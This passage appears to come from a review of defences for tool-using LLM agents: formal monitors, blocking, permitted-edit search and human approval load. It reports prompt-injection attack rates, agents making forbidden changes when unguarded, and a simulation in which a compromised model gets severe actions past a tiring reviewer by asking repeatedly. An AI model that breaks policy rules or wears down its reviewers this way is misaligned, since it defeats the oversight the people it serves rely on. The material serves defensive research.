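The guard's main problem was failing to recognise danger. In a separate test of 324 actions, it classified 80% correctly, but only half of the 58 that came from tasks with traps. *OSGuard* is therefore better evidence about unreliable guards than about the effects of blocking, which can only be observed when the guard blocks something.

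### Two tests of checks written as code

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran the test that the verifier tax study left out. Their monitor checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, a programming language that can also express proofs, and they proved that the monitor's decisions match the rules' formal meaning. They tested it on the successor to tau-bench with five Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters.

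Without the monitor, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks, and in 28 of 1,390 runs they made changes that the rules forbid. They made no such changes with the monitor, but task success fell to 68.9% when the monitor's message included only the fact that it had not executed the call, and to 70.9% when the message also included the broken rule and a hint. Only the first drop was statistically significant.

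Even if all 28 rule-breaking runs had counted as successes, subtracting them would leave the unguarded agents with a safe success rate of about 70.7% under these rules. The monitor with hints therefore kept about as many safe completions and removed the unsafe ones. But the rules cover only part of the written policy. A language-model judge still flagged 6.5% of the runs with hints, compared with 9.7% of the unguarded runs, though some of its flags were mistaken.

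Blocking can even help an agent finish. If an agent cancels the wrong booking, it may be unable to undo the mistake, whereas blocking the cancellation leaves the booking intact. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four short checks for the airline tasks in ordinary code. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with GPT-4o-mini, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2 it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that experiment. They found no gain on retail tasks, where the tools already block many forbidden changes.

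The results depended heavily on the quality of each check. When Reddy and colleagues audited a slightly larger set, the cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked a call. The baggage check was right only 2 times out of 42, and the other 40 times it blocked changes that the correct solution needed. The researchers wrote the checks for the same tasks they tested them on, so the gains might be smaller on new tasks.

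### When a block leaves the agent stuck

Agents can't finish a task if the rules block every way of doing it. Sankar and colleagues showed this on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, by letting agents read data but not change anything. The success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom part of the benchmark, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, success on them stayed at about 75% while the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

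Blocking unsafe actions can also stop legitimate payments. In a small test described in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a strict list of allowed actions lowered success on ordinary banking tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The list added no protection in that test because the models had already resisted every attack. In a replay of recorded runs reported in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a general set of formal rules flagged 19 of 24 harmless banking runs.

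In other cases a permitted route exists but the agent doesn't find it. Reddy and colleagues describe a task in which GPT-4o-mini kept failing the same check and failed all five attempts. In Sankar and colleagues' test, one of the smaller Qwen models made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions when it got no explanation. With hints, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 distinct actions.

Sometimes an agent should stop after an action is blocked. In one of Sah and colleagues' airline runs, a customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and demanded a refund, but the record showed an older booking. The verifier blocked the cancellation, and the agent correctly explained the policy and handed the case to a person. The share of blocked actions that an agent later completes is therefore a poor measure of recovery. It was only 9.1% in Sankar and colleagues' test with hints, although the agents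 completed most of their tasks.

### Finding a permitted alternative

A monitor could also suggest a call that the rules allow. Sankar and colleagues built a search for this. Given a blocked call with arguments $x$, it looks through a limited set $C$ of edits for

$$x' \in C \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{EditOK}(x, x') \ \text{ and } \ D(x') = \text{allow}$$

Here $D$ is the monitor's decision, and $\mathrm{EditOK}$ is a developer's definition of which edits preserve what the user wanted. Lean returns the new call with a proof that the monitor would allow it.

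The researchers ran the search on 1,613 recorded denials. A wrong argument caused 252 of them, and the search found a permitted edit for 88 of those, usually in about two milliseconds. Most of the other denied actions needed something that no edit can supply, such as an earlier step or the customer's consent. A plan like Soteria's can supply missing steps, which may be why the agents in the Soteria study finished so many more tasks.

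The agents in Sankar and colleagues' test never received these suggestions, so their effect is unknown. In 22 cases the agent later made the same correction by itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. But an agent that can correct itself is probably better at the rest of the task too, so the correction may not explain all of the difference.

A permitted call may also be the wrong one. Of the 88 edits, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method, which doesn't help a customer who has closed that account. For the electricity bill, the nearest permitted payment is probably one to the company's saved account. That is the right payment if someone tampered with the bill, but not if the company really has changed banks, so the assistant should ask the user.

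### Human approvals as a cost

Asking the user takes up her time, and most comparisons of defences leave that out. Kolluri and colleagues count it. They run an agent on ordinary tasks and let $v(\tau_i)$ be the number of tool calls in run $\tau_i$ that fail the policy check and so need a person's approval. They then calculate

$$\text{load} = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{completed}} v(\tau_i), \qquad \mathrm{TCR}@k = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{\,i : \text{completed and } v(\tau_i) \le k\,\}\big|$$

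Suppose an assistant gets four tasks. It completes three of them, with zero, one and four approvals, and fails the last. The load is 5, TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50% and TCR@4 is 75%.

In effect, earlier studies measured CaMeL and FIDES at TCR@0 but compared them with undefended agents that had unlimited approvals. This made the defences seem to reduce task completion more than they did.

PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that takes the policy into account when planning, must state why it needs to open untrusted data and which calls it will make afterwards. If it only has to report something to the user, it opens the data without asking her to vouch for the data. The table shows results on AgentDojo for two models.

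| Model | Agent | Completed, unlimited approvals | Completed, no approvals | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 72.2% | 28.0% | 59.4 |
| | FIDES | 56.3% | 50.3% | 7.8 |
| | PRUDENTIA | 61.4% | 42.5% | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| | FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| | PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed less than a fifth as many approvals as FIDES and completed slightly more tasks. With GPT-4o it needed three times as many, so the method seems to depend on a capable planner. The approval count makes weak agents look better than they are, because it excludes approvals on tasks they failed. PRUDENTIA used roughly two to six times as many input tokens as FIDES, although many were cached and therefore cheaper to process.

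On WASP, a benchmark in which agents comment or vote on simulated websites, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals, while the ordinary agent needed between 1.0 and 3.7 per task. PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model, because its planner never saw the injected text that distracted the ordinary agent. These tasks suit PRUDENTIA well because the agent can decide what to do without reading anyone's post.

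In their AgentDojo tests, Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user accepts every genuine request and stops every malicious one. They did not test whether people actually do this. Vouching for data makes the assumption riskier. If a user vouches for an email with ten tasks and overlooks an eleventh that an attacker added, she approves that one too.

Users often stop checking what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. A developer can instead let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic says this cut approval prompts in Claude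 Code by 84%. Sandboxing works only if someone has set the sandbox's limits correctly.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. They assumed that the reviewer catches a harmful request with probability

$$h = 0.9 \times 0.93^{k} \times \max(0.3,\ 1 - 0.3L)$$

$k$ is the number of earlier attempts and requests by the attacker, and $L$ is the average number of requests an ordinary task produces. When $L = 0.57$, the reviewer catches 75% of first attempts but only 36% of those made after ten earlier ones.

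In the simulation, a strict monitor alone let a fully compromised model succeed in 23% of cases. Adding human review of actions that followed untrusted text cut this to 9%. With review and no monitor, the attacker always got a severe action through by asking repeatedly. The exact figures depend on the assumed formula, but the last result is plausible for any reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes and faces unlimited requests.

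### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies measures safe completion, approvals by real people and attack success on the same tasks. The first two measures are easy to combine by adding a limit on approvals to the safe success rate, which counts tasks with the right outcome ($R_i = 1$) and no broken rule ($V_i = 0$). If $h_i$ is the number of approvals the agent requested, the share of tasks completed safely with at most $k$ approvals is

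$$\mathrm{SSR}@k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,(1 - V_i)\,\mathbf{1}[h_i \le k]$$

Testers would report this with and without an attacker, next to the attack success rate. If the agent is right to refuse, the refusal should count as the right outcome. Independent reviewers should look for violations of the written policy, as in a fairer test of Soteria.

Testers could isolate the effect of a block by saving the system's state at the first forbidden call and continuing from there several times under different conditions. The call would go through in one continuation, and in the others the agent would get a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, a permitted alternative, or a decision from a real person. This comparison is difficult to make with separate runs. In Sankar and colleagues' test, the largest model solved 43 tasks in the runs with bare refusals that it failed in the runs that offered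 hints, but it never received a hint in 35 of those tasks, so hints can't explain the difference there.

The test should use current leading models and the kind of attacker that Narisetty and colleagues propose, who knows the rules and tries to mislead the reviewer. It should also include more than 1,390 runs per condition, because that many were not enough to distinguish a drop of 1.8 points from chance.

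If agents completed tasks safely as often after a refusal with a reason as after being offered a permitted alternative, a simple monitor would be enough without a planner. If they often failed after a refusal but succeeded when given an alternative, that would be a strong reason to use planners that can find one. If safe completion rose only when people approved many actions, the defence would mostly be moving the work back to the user.
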